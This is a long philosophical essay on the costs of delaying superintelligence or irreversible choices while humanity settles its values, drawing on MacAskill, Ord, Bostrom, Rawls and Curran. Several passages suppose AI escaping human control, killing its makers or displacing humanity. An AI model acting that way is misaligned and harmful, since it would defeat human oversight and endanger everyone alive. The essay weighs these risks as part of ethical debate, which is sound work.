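# Who Bears the Cost of Waiting for Humanity to Settle Its Values

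## What waiting to settle values means and what it would hold back

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting from centuries to a million years, in which humanity would work out what is of value before taking steps it could not undo. Its best-known advocates are William MacAskill and Toby Ord, Oxford philosophers who helped found effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good. They imagine a world that is already safe from extinction and has far better technology than ours. People there would wait to settle other star systems until they had a clearer idea of what they wanted the future to contain.

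While humanity waits, people go on dying, falling ill and living in poverty. How much is lost by waiting, and who loses it, depends on what the world puts off. MacAskill and Ord think mainly of space. The same reasoning could extend to advanced AI, above all to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Delaying starships by a year would not harm a cancer patient, but she could die if the delay held back a cure that AI would have found.

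### The proposal and the reasons for it

MacAskill described the idea in a January 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Humanity would first cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing. By then it would have much more technology and intelligence to draw on. Then perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable, without moving to the stars or building civilisation in any particular way. By September, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he had extended the period to perhaps a million years. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he writes of many centuries.

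Ord made the idea central to *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. He divides the future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its prospects is low and stays low. The long reflection comes second, and achieving humanity's potential comes third. He guesses that the reflection would last centuries or more, and longer still for projects such as settling other galaxies (quoted in MichaelA 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in the 2019 research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where they asked whether such a period would be warranted and how anyone would run it. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* lists these lengths along with "thousands or millions of years",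 from the writer Wei Dai. The longest proposals are several thousand times the shortest, and nobody claims to have calculated any of them.

The main reason for waiting is humanity's record of moral error. Aristotle thought hard about ethics yet defended slavery. Kant was an early advocate of universal democracy, but he also ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally deep errors without noticing. If so, keeping options open is valuable because a society that has not committed itself can still act on what it learns later (economists call this option value). Lock-in, a state in which nobody can change particular values or institutions anymore, would remove that ability.

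Better technology also makes a mistake about values more serious. Preference utilitarians want people to get what they want, and hedonistic utilitarians want people to feel good. Today the two mostly favour the same policies, but MacAskill expects them to build very different worlds when technological limits are few. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) gives a starker case from population ethics. Totalists value a population by adding up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists add up only how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the threshold is 1 and we create a billion people with a welfare of 0.5 each. Totalists would count this as a gain of 500 million, and critical-level theorists would count it as a loss of 500 million.

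In a 2018 essay that MichaelA excerpts, Lukas Gloor argues that the appeal to option value is weaker than it looks. Careful, open-minded people would use their options well, but if such people control the future, most of the worst outcomes have already been averted. The danger lies in futures where things go badly wrong and nobody gets to reflect. Gloor was writing about the case for preventing extinction, but his doubt also applies to the case for waiting, because waiting improves the future only if somebody listens to its results.

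MacAskill defends a wait of 10,000 years by comparing it with the time available. He estimates that Earth has another half a billion to a billion years, and 10,000 years is a thousandth of one per cent of a billion. He likens the wait to the few minutes a person ought to spend thinking before choosing a career. But that person also gets the career, whereas nearly everyone who lived during the wait would die before the answer came. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, counts some 500 generations in 10,000 years.

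### Three things a wait could hold back

The broadest form of waiting would stop the development of advanced AI itself. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that he expects superintelligence to speed up medicine so much that it could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If he is right, the people who would lose most from a halt are those who would otherwise have lived just long enough to benefit. For example, a healthy twenty-year-old can wait ten years, but an eighty-five-year-old woman with heart failure probably wouldn't live that long.

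A narrower wait would let laboratories build such systems but keep them out of wide use. Research there could then continue, perhaps including medical research, so patients might lose less. The burden would shift towards those without access, most likely poorer clinics, firms and governments. Much would depend on the wording of the rule. A ban on AI systems that run companies would not affect a drug-discovery programme, but a ban on all use outside tests would end it.

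The narrowest form of waiting would rule out only decisions that nobody could reverse, such as settling space or giving the world a permanent constitution. Hardly anyone now alive would be worse off. It would delay, or perhaps prevent, the existence of possible future people in other star systems, and opinions differ on whether that is a loss to anyone.

MacAskill and Ord argue for delaying only irreversible decisions. MacAskill's reflecting society has vast intelligence at its disposal, so advanced AI presumably already exists. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he discusses obedient AI systems that run the economy. He thinks it would be reckless to tell those systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them produce arguments while humans judge right and wrong, handing over that judgement gradually if at all. Ord says that life and progress in most areas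 would continue, and he compares the reflection to the Renaissance, which spread over centuries and many fields. Humanity would not have to finish reflecting before it acted, but it would need enough confidence in the broad shape of its aim before each bold and possibly irreversible step.

Whether waiting would hurt people alive today depends largely on the order of events. MacAskill puts the reflection after extinction risk has fallen to nearly zero, and adds that humanity may have fixed poverty and the other bad problems of the present "along the way". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*, he places it in a time of post-scarcity, when today's urgent problems have gone. On that timetable, today's poor and sick would lose nothing to the reflection, because it would begin after such problems had ended. But MacAskill says only "maybe" about fixing poverty, and he thought it very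 unlikely that events would follow such an orderly course.

Suppose instead that superintelligence comes within reach while the world still has malaria, dementia and slums. If people insist on settling their values before they build or use it, those who are now ill and poor will suffer longer, and many of them will die before the wait ends. They would lose little if humanity used it against disease and poverty at once and postponed only the lasting decisions. Ord leaves room for this when he allows that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until later. Reflecting first and treating the sick afterwards would do much more harm than the policy he defends, so anyone who favours it needs a separate argument.

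Medicine against ageing is an awkward case even for the narrowest wait. *The Precipice*, as excerpted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), includes genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to take on new biological forms among its examples of steps to think over. Stocker likewise assumes that a great extension of human lifespans is the sort of thing the reflection would have to consider first. A patient could stop taking a drug that slowed ageing, but the society that grew up around such drugs, with very old people holding on to property and office, might prove irreversible. A government could allow the treatment but limit terms of office, and so keep most of the medical benefit without settling the larger question. Without such an arrangement, a wait that seems to concern only expansion into space would deprive people now alive of their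 best hope of a longer life.

### The present death toll, and how much of it belongs to a delay

Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. People who want to say how much harm waiting does usually start from this figure. It leaves out suffering short of death, including illness and extreme poverty.

Only some of these deaths can be attributed to a delay, however. A death counts only if the thing held back would have saved that person in time and nothing else would have. Many young children, for instance, die for lack of vaccines and treatments that already exist. Superintelligence might get the medicines to them, but so could money and clinics, and a delay to AI stops neither. Other people would die anyway during the years it takes to test, manufacture and distribute any new therapy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that advanced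 AI has an even chance of working as hoped, in which case it would prevent half of all deaths in a given year, and that otherwise it would change nothing. A year's delay would then lead to about 15 million more deaths in expectation, a quarter of the full toll. If there is a real chance that AI would kill people, that figure would be lower.

At 62 million deaths a year, MacAskill's 10,000 years would bring about 620 billion deaths, more than seventy times the number of people now alive. This total does not describe his proposal, because it assumes that today's medicine and poverty would persist throughout, whereas he expects neither to remain when the period begins. At most about eight billion of those who die, little more than one in a hundred, could be people alive today. The rest have not been born, and some might never be if the world took another course.

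It would not be a good estimate even if nothing improved, because so many people today are young that deaths are few relative to the population. In a population of constant size, the number who die each year is the population divided by life expectancy. The totals below use MacAskill's ten billion people and two life expectancies from Bostrom: 73 years, roughly the present world figure, and about 1,400 years, which he calculates for people who kept a healthy young adult's yearly risk of death.

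| Assumption | Deaths a year | Deaths in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Today's toll continues unchanged | 62 million | 620 billion |
| Ten billion people, life expectancy 73 years | 137 million | 1.4 trillion |
| Ten billion people, life expectancy 1,400 years | 7 million | 71 billion |

The last two rows describe reflections of the same length by populations of the same size, and differ only in whether people may use medicine that stops ageing. So knowing how long a wait lasts is little help in judging how much people would lose by it, unless we also know what the society allows in the meantime.

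### Critics of the wait

Hanson doubts that anyone could prevent irreversible steps without restricting the rest of life. He argues that small local choices tend to move in the same direction, and that within a few decades they add up to changes a society could undo only with enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to world government. He also thinks the wait might never end. People would grow used to a static world and come to see it as proper, and if ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

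MichaelA replies to a reader with a similar worry that the reflection does not require stopping every action with long-term effects, only those that might turn out to be major and irreversible mistakes. People could still do minor things and things they were already confident were good. Ord also hopes to need only the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

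This reply shows that waiting need not freeze the world, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson's point about changes that nobody decides on, such as the growth of car-dependent cities. A modest agreement might enforce a rule against settling other stars, because the banned act is clear and few actors could commit it. A rule against drifting into new family structures or new kinds of work would need the apparatus he fears. If advocates limit themselves to rules of the first kind, they avoid most of his objection but give up some of the protection against lock-in that they wanted. Either way, his worry that the wait might never end remains, since nobody has proposed a test for when humanity has thought long enough. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), which is generally sympathetic to moral inquiry, raises the same problem of how anyone could know that the process was complete.

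Stocker writes more directly about who would bear the burden. He thinks a few people, perhaps philosophers with time to think and read, would find the reflection wonderful. Many others would have to give up gains within their own lifetimes, such as those from new technologies, for the sake of people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked after the failed revolutions of 1848 whether the living must serve as pillars for a floor on which others will one day dance. Stocker expects some people to break the agreement, because the first to reach the galaxy would win so much, and thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop them. He adds that getting to safety in the first place may require irreversible choices about world government or enhancing human intelligence, which are choices the reflection was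 meant to examine.

The same reply helps here up to a point. If the reflection holds back only irreversible steps and ordinary life keeps improving, most people give up very little, and Herzen's image fits them badly, though it does fit those whose only hope is a forbidden technology. The reply doesn't answer Stocker's worry about sequence, because a world government set up to make humanity safe could be as permanent as anything the reflection was meant to postpone.

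If waiting stopped economic growth, that would be a greater harm. Growth lets most people see their own lives improve without taking anything from their neighbours. When it stops, one person's gain is more often another's loss, and people put effort into politics instead of production. The reflection itself might also suffer and reach worse answers, because mistakes in commerce and engineering have consequences that mistakes in seminars do not.

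Ord's version doesn't call for that, although a permanent bar on leaving the solar system would presumably limit growth in the very long run. Even a deliberate delay to superintelligence need not freeze the economy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, describe a plan to slow AI under which the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. These are one plan's very bold projections, but they show that some people who favour slowing down are far from wanting stagnation.

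### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Most of these objections are weaker if the reflection is short, and several writers now think it could be. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that a thousand-year freeze isn't tenable, and reports that Ord never meant his version as an exact proposal. The essay borrows its main premise from researchers at Forethought, an institute where MacAskill now works: once AI can do intellectual work by itself and computing gets cheaper, a society can do enormously more thinking. At some point, AI-assisted reflection might make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Some people have begun to call this a "deep reflection".

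A five-year reflection would make a great difference to those who wait. At today's rate, about 310 million people die in five years, which is a terrible number but one two-thousandth of the 620 billion. A middle-aged person could expect to live through the reflection and enjoy whatever came after it. Nobody alive today could expect to live through even the shortest of the older proposals, unless medicine changed a great deal.

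But a society that wants AI to do its thinking has to build the AI first. Someone who favours a deep reflection therefore can't also favour holding back advanced AI until the reflection is over, so the wait in question is one that lets AI development continue. That society also has to take the risks of building such systems before anyone has settled what they are for.

It is uncertain whether the speed is real. In 2020 Stocker considered a version of the idea, citing estimates that all human thinking to date amounts to about 10<sup>36</sup> computations and that a planet-sized computer could do 10<sup>42</sup> a second, enough to repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. This did not reassure him much, because humanity might make a permanent mistake while building the machine, and because moral philosophy may not be solvable by computation in the way mathematics is. A reader of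 *For A Deep Reflection* objects that present AI systems recombine human ideas but do little original thinking, and that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them in the world. The objection about originality may soon be out of date, but the one about testing seems more durable. If part of moral knowledge comes from living under an institution for a generation and seeing what it does to people, faster computers will not speed up that part.

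Human reflection is also slow. In MacAskill's 2018 account, machines supply arguments and humans decide, but ten billion humans cannot read, argue and change their minds a thousand times faster than they do now. A few hundred could perhaps keep up with help, but the reflection would then be theirs rather than humanity's. MacAskill's aims have since become more modest in some respects. He told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In a conversation with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued against aiming at any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

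### Waiting for values and waiting for safety

People also want to delay advanced AI for a different reason, which is that it might escape human control and kill everyone. In this report, "waiting for safety" means delay that lowers the chance of such a catastrophe, and "waiting for values" means delay that improves our judgement of what is good. The two can overlap, because a five-year pause gives both engineers and philosophers more time, and because a badly chosen goal in a powerful system could itself cause a catastrophe. But once engineers can make an AI system reliably do what its owners ask, most of the safety case for delay is gone, even though we may be no closer to knowing what the owners ought to ask for.

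The two kinds of waiting also affect the people who wait differently. Someone who waits two years for a safer system risks dying in that time but gains a better chance of surviving the technology's arrival. A patient who delays an operation until the surgeon has had more practice makes the same kind of trade. But someone who waits for humanity to settle its values may get nothing in return. An eighty-year-old, for example, gains little from a better theory of what to do with the galaxy.

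Most of the published calculations concern safety. In Bostrom's models of how long to wait, the chance of catastrophe falls as safety research proceeds, but the models have no term for better moral judgement. The earlier work he reviews likewise weighs growth or longer life against the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also concerns the safety of the systems, and reports that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a few per cent chance of catastrophe. None of these results can be used to work out how long humanity should spend on ethics. That would require an estimate of how much a year of reflection improves the eventual choice, and nobody has a credible way to make that estimate.

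The calculations also depend on whose interests they count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which counts people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which includes all the possible future generations whose existence may depend on what we do now. He adopts the person-affecting perspective in his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, apparently his own, adds that he would not defend it as the correct stance all things considered. On a person-affecting view, a wait for values has to prove worthwhile within the lifetimes of people now living. A deep reflection lasting a few years might do so, but a wait of 10,000 years could not. On an impersonal view, even the longest wait could be worthwhile if it improved the future enough, and most of the people who lost by waiting would not be the ones who gained.

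## Present people and future people: who gains from the wait

The impersonal case for waiting owes much to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which begins as an argument for hurrying. Bostrom observes that stars are burning with nobody to use their energy. He asks how many lives an advanced civilisation could have supported with that energy, and so how many lives humanity forgoes each time it puts off settling space.

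### From an argument for speed to an argument for safety

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. With very advanced technology, a computer built around one star could perhaps perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> or fewer. Computers around all the stars could then run 10<sup>38</sup> simulated human minds at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also makes an estimate for biological humans alone, assuming ten billion per star. On that estimate, each second of delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives. He leaves out a far higher estimate because no known technology could use all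 the energy it assumes.

The people in these totals will never exist, so nobody dies when an uninhabited star burns. The totals matter only to someone who thinks it good to add happy people to the world. Bostrom assumes that these people's lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy too, and that welfare counts no less because it comes late. He thinks he could relax the last two somewhat, as long as a significant part of what is valuable still adds up in this way.

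Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should choose safety over faster technological development whenever the two conflict. They should develop technology as fast as possible if humanity were certain to reach the stars, but it might go extinct first. Suppose a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while cutting extinction risk by one percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9, would save a hundredth of it. The cut would therefore be worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom puts the figure at over ten million because galaxies last for billions of years. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

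The table below shows a hypothetical case in which a ten-year wait for safer AI lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. It uses the biological estimate, a billion-year future and today's toll of 62 million deaths a year, and assumes AI would have prevented all of those deaths.

| | Lost through waiting ten years | Gained from the lower risk (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Up to 620 million deaths | 80 million deaths avoided |
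| Possible future people | 10<sup>22</sup> lives that never begin | 10<sup>28</sup> additional lives |

People now alive lose nearly eight times as much from the wait as they gain. Even if AI would have prevented only a quarter of the deaths, they still lose about twice as much as they gain. Possible future people gain a million times as much as they lose. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses, and the 620 million deaths make no visible difference to that total.

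Some supporters of faster AI development think this result discredits giving possible lives full weight. They object that if enough possible people are counted, the interests of the eight billion people now alive barely affect any decision, and that no theory with that implication should guide policy. They would object even if they thought AI was more dangerous. The objection is serious, but people can accept it and still want to wait, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

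### When only particular people count

*Astronomical Waste* has a section, often forgotten by later readers, on a person-affecting utilitarian, whose obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist. If nobody now alive will live to see humanity settle space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives (the population in 2003). Bostrom puts that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important to such a utilitarian, but she might reasonably decide she could do more good by working on malaria.

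He then argues that a breakthrough against ageing might allow some people now alive to survive that long. Given the poor record of technological forecasts, he thinks it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1 per cent. Those who survived could live for billions of years with greatly expanded abilities. How much that is worth depends on whether extra life and mental power lose their value as quickly as extra money does. On money, he remarks that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. If life and mental power don't lose value that quickly, even a 1 per cent chance has enormous expected value, and speed matters again because people have to live long enough to benefit. The total utilitarian always puts safety first, but the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe.

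Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence takes up that second balance. This is a different question from the one in his 2003 article, so the paper need not mean he changed his mind. In a footnote, he still cites the 2003 article as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best from the impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk.

How much present people gain from waiting depends mostly on how quickly the wait reduces the danger. About 0.8 per cent of the people now alive die each year. If we count only deaths, and assume AI would have prevented all of them, waiting benefits present people as a group when each year cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only a quarter of them, the threshold falls to 0.2 points. Someone who thinks a five-year pause would halve a 20 per cent risk can therefore support it without giving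 future generations any weight. Someone who starts from a risk of 2 per cent could support a pause of at most about two and a half years, even if it removed the danger entirely. This rough test ignores how many years each person stands to lose, which the formal models of waiting times include. But it suggests that much of the disagreement over pausing AI is about the size of the risk, and that people who agree on the ethics could still disagree about a pause.

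Present people also care about those who come after them. In a LessWrong discussion of his paper, Bostrom accepts that wanting one's children to have happy lives favours a longer wait, other things being equal, and adds that wanting the same for one's parents favours a shorter one. Many people also want humanity itself to continue, and would be appalled to learn that theirs was the last generation even if everyone in it could live out a full life. A person-affecting view can count this wish because the people who hold it already exist.

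Sceptics answer that people save very little for distant descendants, so they can't care much about them or value humanity's survival above their own comfort. But nobody in 1800 could have made humanity's survival noticeably more likely by saving more, so savings are a poor measure of how much people want humanity to survive. Without a good measure, we have no reason to think this wish is either trivial or overriding.

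The wish to have descendants is a much better reason to wait for safety than to wait for humanity to settle its values. People who want descendants usually want them to be recognisable. An open-ended moral inquiry might lead people to favour a way of life that its first participants would have hated, so someone who mainly wanted to pass on her own way of life might prefer to fix it in place now.

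### Whether the wait takes from the poor to give to the rich

If incomes keep growing by 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as we are. Asking today's poor to give up medicine or growth for the sake of these richer people looks like taxing the poor to benefit the rich. Economists allow for this difference in wealth when they discount future benefits. In the standard formula, which descends from Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving, the discount rate is *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its worth as people get richer, and *δ* is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. With *g* at 2 per cent, *η* at 1 and *δ* at zero, an extra pound for someone a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as an extra pound for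 someone today.

Utilitarianism still demands a lot from the present generation. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which, without pure time preference, the present generation must save at least two thirds of its output. Arrow called that "an incredible and unacceptable strain". Later generations are so numerous, and investment is so productive, that their greater wealth doesn't remove the duty to save.

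The formula also applies better to money than to lives. The term *ηg* gives less weight to small additions to a rich person's income, but it gives us no reason to care less whether she is killed or enslaved. So whether a wait is regressive depends on what it prevents. If it prevents extinction, there would have been no rich future people without it. If it prevents a permanent tyranny, the people it helps would otherwise have been worse off than most of us, so the better off are sacrificing for the worse off. The wait is regressive when it only improves a future that would have been prosperous and free anyway. Much of what people hope to gain from settling values is an improvement of this kind.

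The political philosopher John Rawls drew a similar line by a different argument. He asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. As Mogensen explains Rawls's view, justice requires a generation to save only enough to give society the material base for just institutions, and any further saving is optional. If we treat waiting as a form of saving, people now alive could owe their successors a delay that keeps just institutions from being destroyed, but not one that makes a just and wealthy society even better.

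Rawls gave no figure for the rate of saving, which he thought nobody could yet define precisely, according to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*. In his view, people should ask how much they would be willing to save "at each stage of advance", assuming every other generation follows the same rule. The phrase suggests that a poor society need not carry the same burden as a rich one, which matters for a wait that holds back the whole world at once.

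Rawls's savings principle fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, and if incomes keep growing, the worst off are in the earliest generations, who do the saving. *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* treats this tension as a reason to reject the difference principle for something less egalitarian. *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* adds that earlier generations cannot gain by cooperating with later ones, who can't pay them back for waiting. If people choose rules out of self-interest and know that they all belong to the same generation, they seem to have no reason to agree to save anything.

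Rawls at first said that the people choosing principles of justice would save for later generations because they care about their families. Later he adopted Jane English's suggestion that they should choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. Mogensen finds it unclear what this implies, since we might well want our ancestors to have saved as much as possible. He proposes that the people choosing should treat their own choice as evidence of what other generations, reasoning in the same way, have chosen. They can't cause their ancestors to save, but if they decide to save nothing, they should expect to learn that their ancestors saved nothing either. He doesn't claim that this settles how much they would save.

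English's test is still useful for thinking about delays. Suppose people in 1700 had held back modern medicine and industry for two centuries while they worked out what was good. We would now be living with roughly the technology of the 1820s, and few of us would be grateful. But we might well wish Europeans had settled whether anyone may own another person before they built plantations across the Atlantic. The test favours a delay aimed at preventing a particular grave wrong over a general delay until all ethical questions are settled.

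### What pure time preference would do to the argument

Philosophers mostly reject *δ* because they think a death in 2200 is no less bad than a death now. Bostrom reports that utilitarians usually agree, and says that even with some discounting the forgone lives would be an enormous loss. He is right about the size of the loss, but his figure of ten million years is much more sensitive to discounting. A delay of *t* years multiplies the value of everything that follows by *e*<sup>−*δt*</sup>, so when the risk is small, a one-percentage-point cut in it is worth a delay of about 0.01/*δ* years. That is ten years if *δ* is 0.1 per cent a year, and one year if it is 1 per cent.

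A lasting risk of extinction has the same effect on the sum. If humanity faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out every year, even after it had settled other stars, its future would last a thousand years on average, and a one-point cut would again justify a delay of only about ten years. So even someone who gives full weight to people in the far future can accept Bostrom's figure only if humanity would be safe for an extremely long time once established in space. He may be right that it would be, since a disaster in one star system need not reach the others. But a weapon or a ruler that could cross between stars would shorten the acceptable wait by several orders of magnitude.

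### Whether future people could complain that we did not wait

Suppose that humanity hurries, adopts mistaken values and fixes them in place. A woman in 2300 has a decent life, but people would have had better lives in a society that had thought longer. If we had waited, her ancestors would have met different people or conceived their children at different times, from different sperm and eggs, and she would never have existed. So the hurry did not make her worse off, although it seems natural for her to say that we wronged her.

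Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who made the non-identity problem famous, concluded that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. His analysis has been central to approaches that rely on person-affecting principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. Bostrom noted in a 2003 footnote that any action with a significant effect on the future is very likely to change which people come to exist, so it will typically make no future person better or worse off. Non-identity is also a problem for Rawls's theory. If people want earlier generations to have done whatever led to their own birth, they must approve of the history that happened, however unjust it was. Picchio, who develops Rawls's later account of saving, sets this problem aside.

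The non-identity problem removes most complaints against a long wait. A person who dies of cancer in the year 5000, during a 10,000-year wait, can't complain that the wait deprived her of a cure, because she would not have existed if humanity had moved faster. Almost the only people whose deaths could support such a complaint are those alive when the wait begins. A five-year wait does far less damage, but a larger share of it falls on people who can object, because nearly everyone who dies during it was alive at the start.

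The non-identity problem blocks complaints about futures that are less good than they might have been, except when those futures contain lives so full of suffering that they are not worth living. Someone with such a life can complain that we brought it about, even though she would otherwise never have existed.

Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that future people would have weak claims on us even if the non-identity problem were solved. She works within contractualism, the theory that an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, people may object only on their own behalf, and we compare their complaints individually instead of adding them up. Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005 per cent chance of developing a fatal disease. We can either give them all a preventive pill or use the money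 to cure Arthur, who already has the disease. The pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but Arthur faces near-certain death, and nobody in the large group has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

If the disease strikes people independently, one could reply that about 5,000 actual people will die without the pill, and that their complaints together outnumber his. But an asteroid or a rogue AI kills either everybody or nobody, so no outcome has 5,000 identifiable victims. Each person's complaint about dying is heavily discounted because the precaution so rarely makes a difference. Any theory that is sceptical about adding up small claims has a similar problem, as Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation*.

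The obvious objection is that this argument would also rule out reasonable disaster prevention. Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of ten million, and a distant patient, Donald, who will die without expensive treatment. Surely a government may deal with the volcano instead of treating Donald. She answers that natural disasters recur, so we can expect a standing prevention programme to save people at some point, even if no single project in it is likely to. We can't expect the same of measures against a catastrophe that would probably never have happened anyway.

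Her argument is weaker against a pause in AI than against most projects for the far future, because many people who want a pause think the danger is large and near. If waiting would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10, everyone alive has a complaint against going ahead, which would raise their chance of death by 10 percentage points. A sick man with a 30 per cent chance of being saved by AI would still have a stronger claim, but one with a 5 per cent chance would not. Her argument is much stronger against waiting for humanity to settle its values. Ten more years of moral philosophy can hardly make a detectable difference to the prospects of any particular person in the year 5000, whereas some patients now alive could lose nearly everything.

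### From preventing extinction to getting values right

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, so a bad enough mistake about values would count. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people often use his phrase for the losses from a failed or flawed expansion into space, although his article used it for the losses from a delayed one. While a failed expansion leaves no future, a flawed one may still lead to a future with trillions of people who are glad to be alive.

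Some utilitarians who oppose delay point out that an asteroid would end civilisation, whereas AI systems that displaced humanity might continue it and fill the galaxies with artificial minds. If those minds could be happy, or had preferences that counted morally, most of the value in Bostrom's totals might survive without us. The usual argument for delay would then need another premise, such as that AI systems would feel nothing, that they would pursue things of little worth, or that the human species matters in itself. Critics of delay regard the last of these as mere favouritism towards one's own kind.

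Defenders of delay reply that nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences, and that a system willing to kill its makers is an unpromising successor. Critics answer that we are also uncertain about human rule, which might turn out to be worse. I think the defenders have the stronger argument, because humanity could still hand over power after a delay but could not recover from extinction. Their argument is weaker, though, if people would use the delay to make human control permanent. Nobody can judge how bad an AI takeover would be without first saying what is valuable.

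In theory, the impersonal argument carries over easily from survival to values. Waiting MacAskill's 10,000 years would be worthwhile if it made the rest of a billion-year future more than 0.001 per cent better. Even if a future with mistaken values achieved 90 per cent of what was possible, correcting those values could bring an improvement thousands of times larger than that.

This calculation is suspect because almost any project that might slightly improve the far future would pass the same test. Curran notes that many philosophers object to letting tiny probabilities of giant payoffs dictate what we do. Waiting also faces a problem that efforts to prevent extinction mostly avoid. People with very different values can agree that survival is good, but they can't agree on whether reflection has improved the future, because they would judge the improvement by the values in dispute. A totalist,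 for example, would see a move towards critical-level views as a loss. The wait has positive expected value only if reflection is more likely to correct errors than to introduce them.

People in a good but imperfect future would have no personal grievance about its flaws, because their lives would be worth living and most of them would not have existed otherwise. Their world would fall short only by an impersonal standard, while the people who would have died waiting for a better one are particular individuals. The argument for waiting to settle values is much stronger when the mistake would create vast numbers of miserable lives, for example if humanity wrongly decided that some kind of mind could not suffer and then bred or built it in enormous numbers. But a society could rule out that mistake long before it had a complete theory of the good.

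If humanity lived by somewhat wrong values for 300 years and then corrected them, it would lose at most 300 years' worth of a billion-year future. By Bostrom's reasoning, that loss is negligible, just as the loss from a delay of the same length would be. Only mistakes that nobody can correct cause large losses on this scale. So even someone who accepts the whole impersonal argument has a reason to postpone lock-in, but very little reason to postpone a cure for heart disease until humanity has settled its values.

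## Models of how long a person now alive would choose to wait

Bostrom bases his 2026 working paper on a comparison between building superintelligence and having a risky heart operation. A patient who could wait for a more skilful surgeon has to weigh the risk of dying in surgery now against the risk of dying while she waits. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong analogy, because someone who declines to play stays healthy, whereas everyone now alive will die of something if nothing changes. He therefore asks which launch date would give existing people the most life, where launching means putting superintelligence into full use. His models are all about waiting for safety, but with a small change they also apply to waiting for humanity to settle its values.

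### Launching now or never

The simplest model has only two options, to launch today or never. Bostrom takes 40 years as the average time that people now alive have left, which is roughly the world life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. After a successful launch, he supposes, rejuvenation medicine would keep everybody's yearly risk of death at a healthy young adult's level, about 0.07 per cent, which gives the average of 1,400 further years mentioned earlier. After a failed launch, everyone dies at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

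(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The threshold is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good. The dispute is mostly about when to launch superintelligence, since hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they seem to Bostrom to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

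### When to launch

In the timing model, waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the chance of catastrophe, but people go on dying in the meantime. The model has these parts:

- *m*<sub>0</sub> is the mortality hazard before the launch, meaning a person's chance of dying per year. Someone with 40 years left has a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
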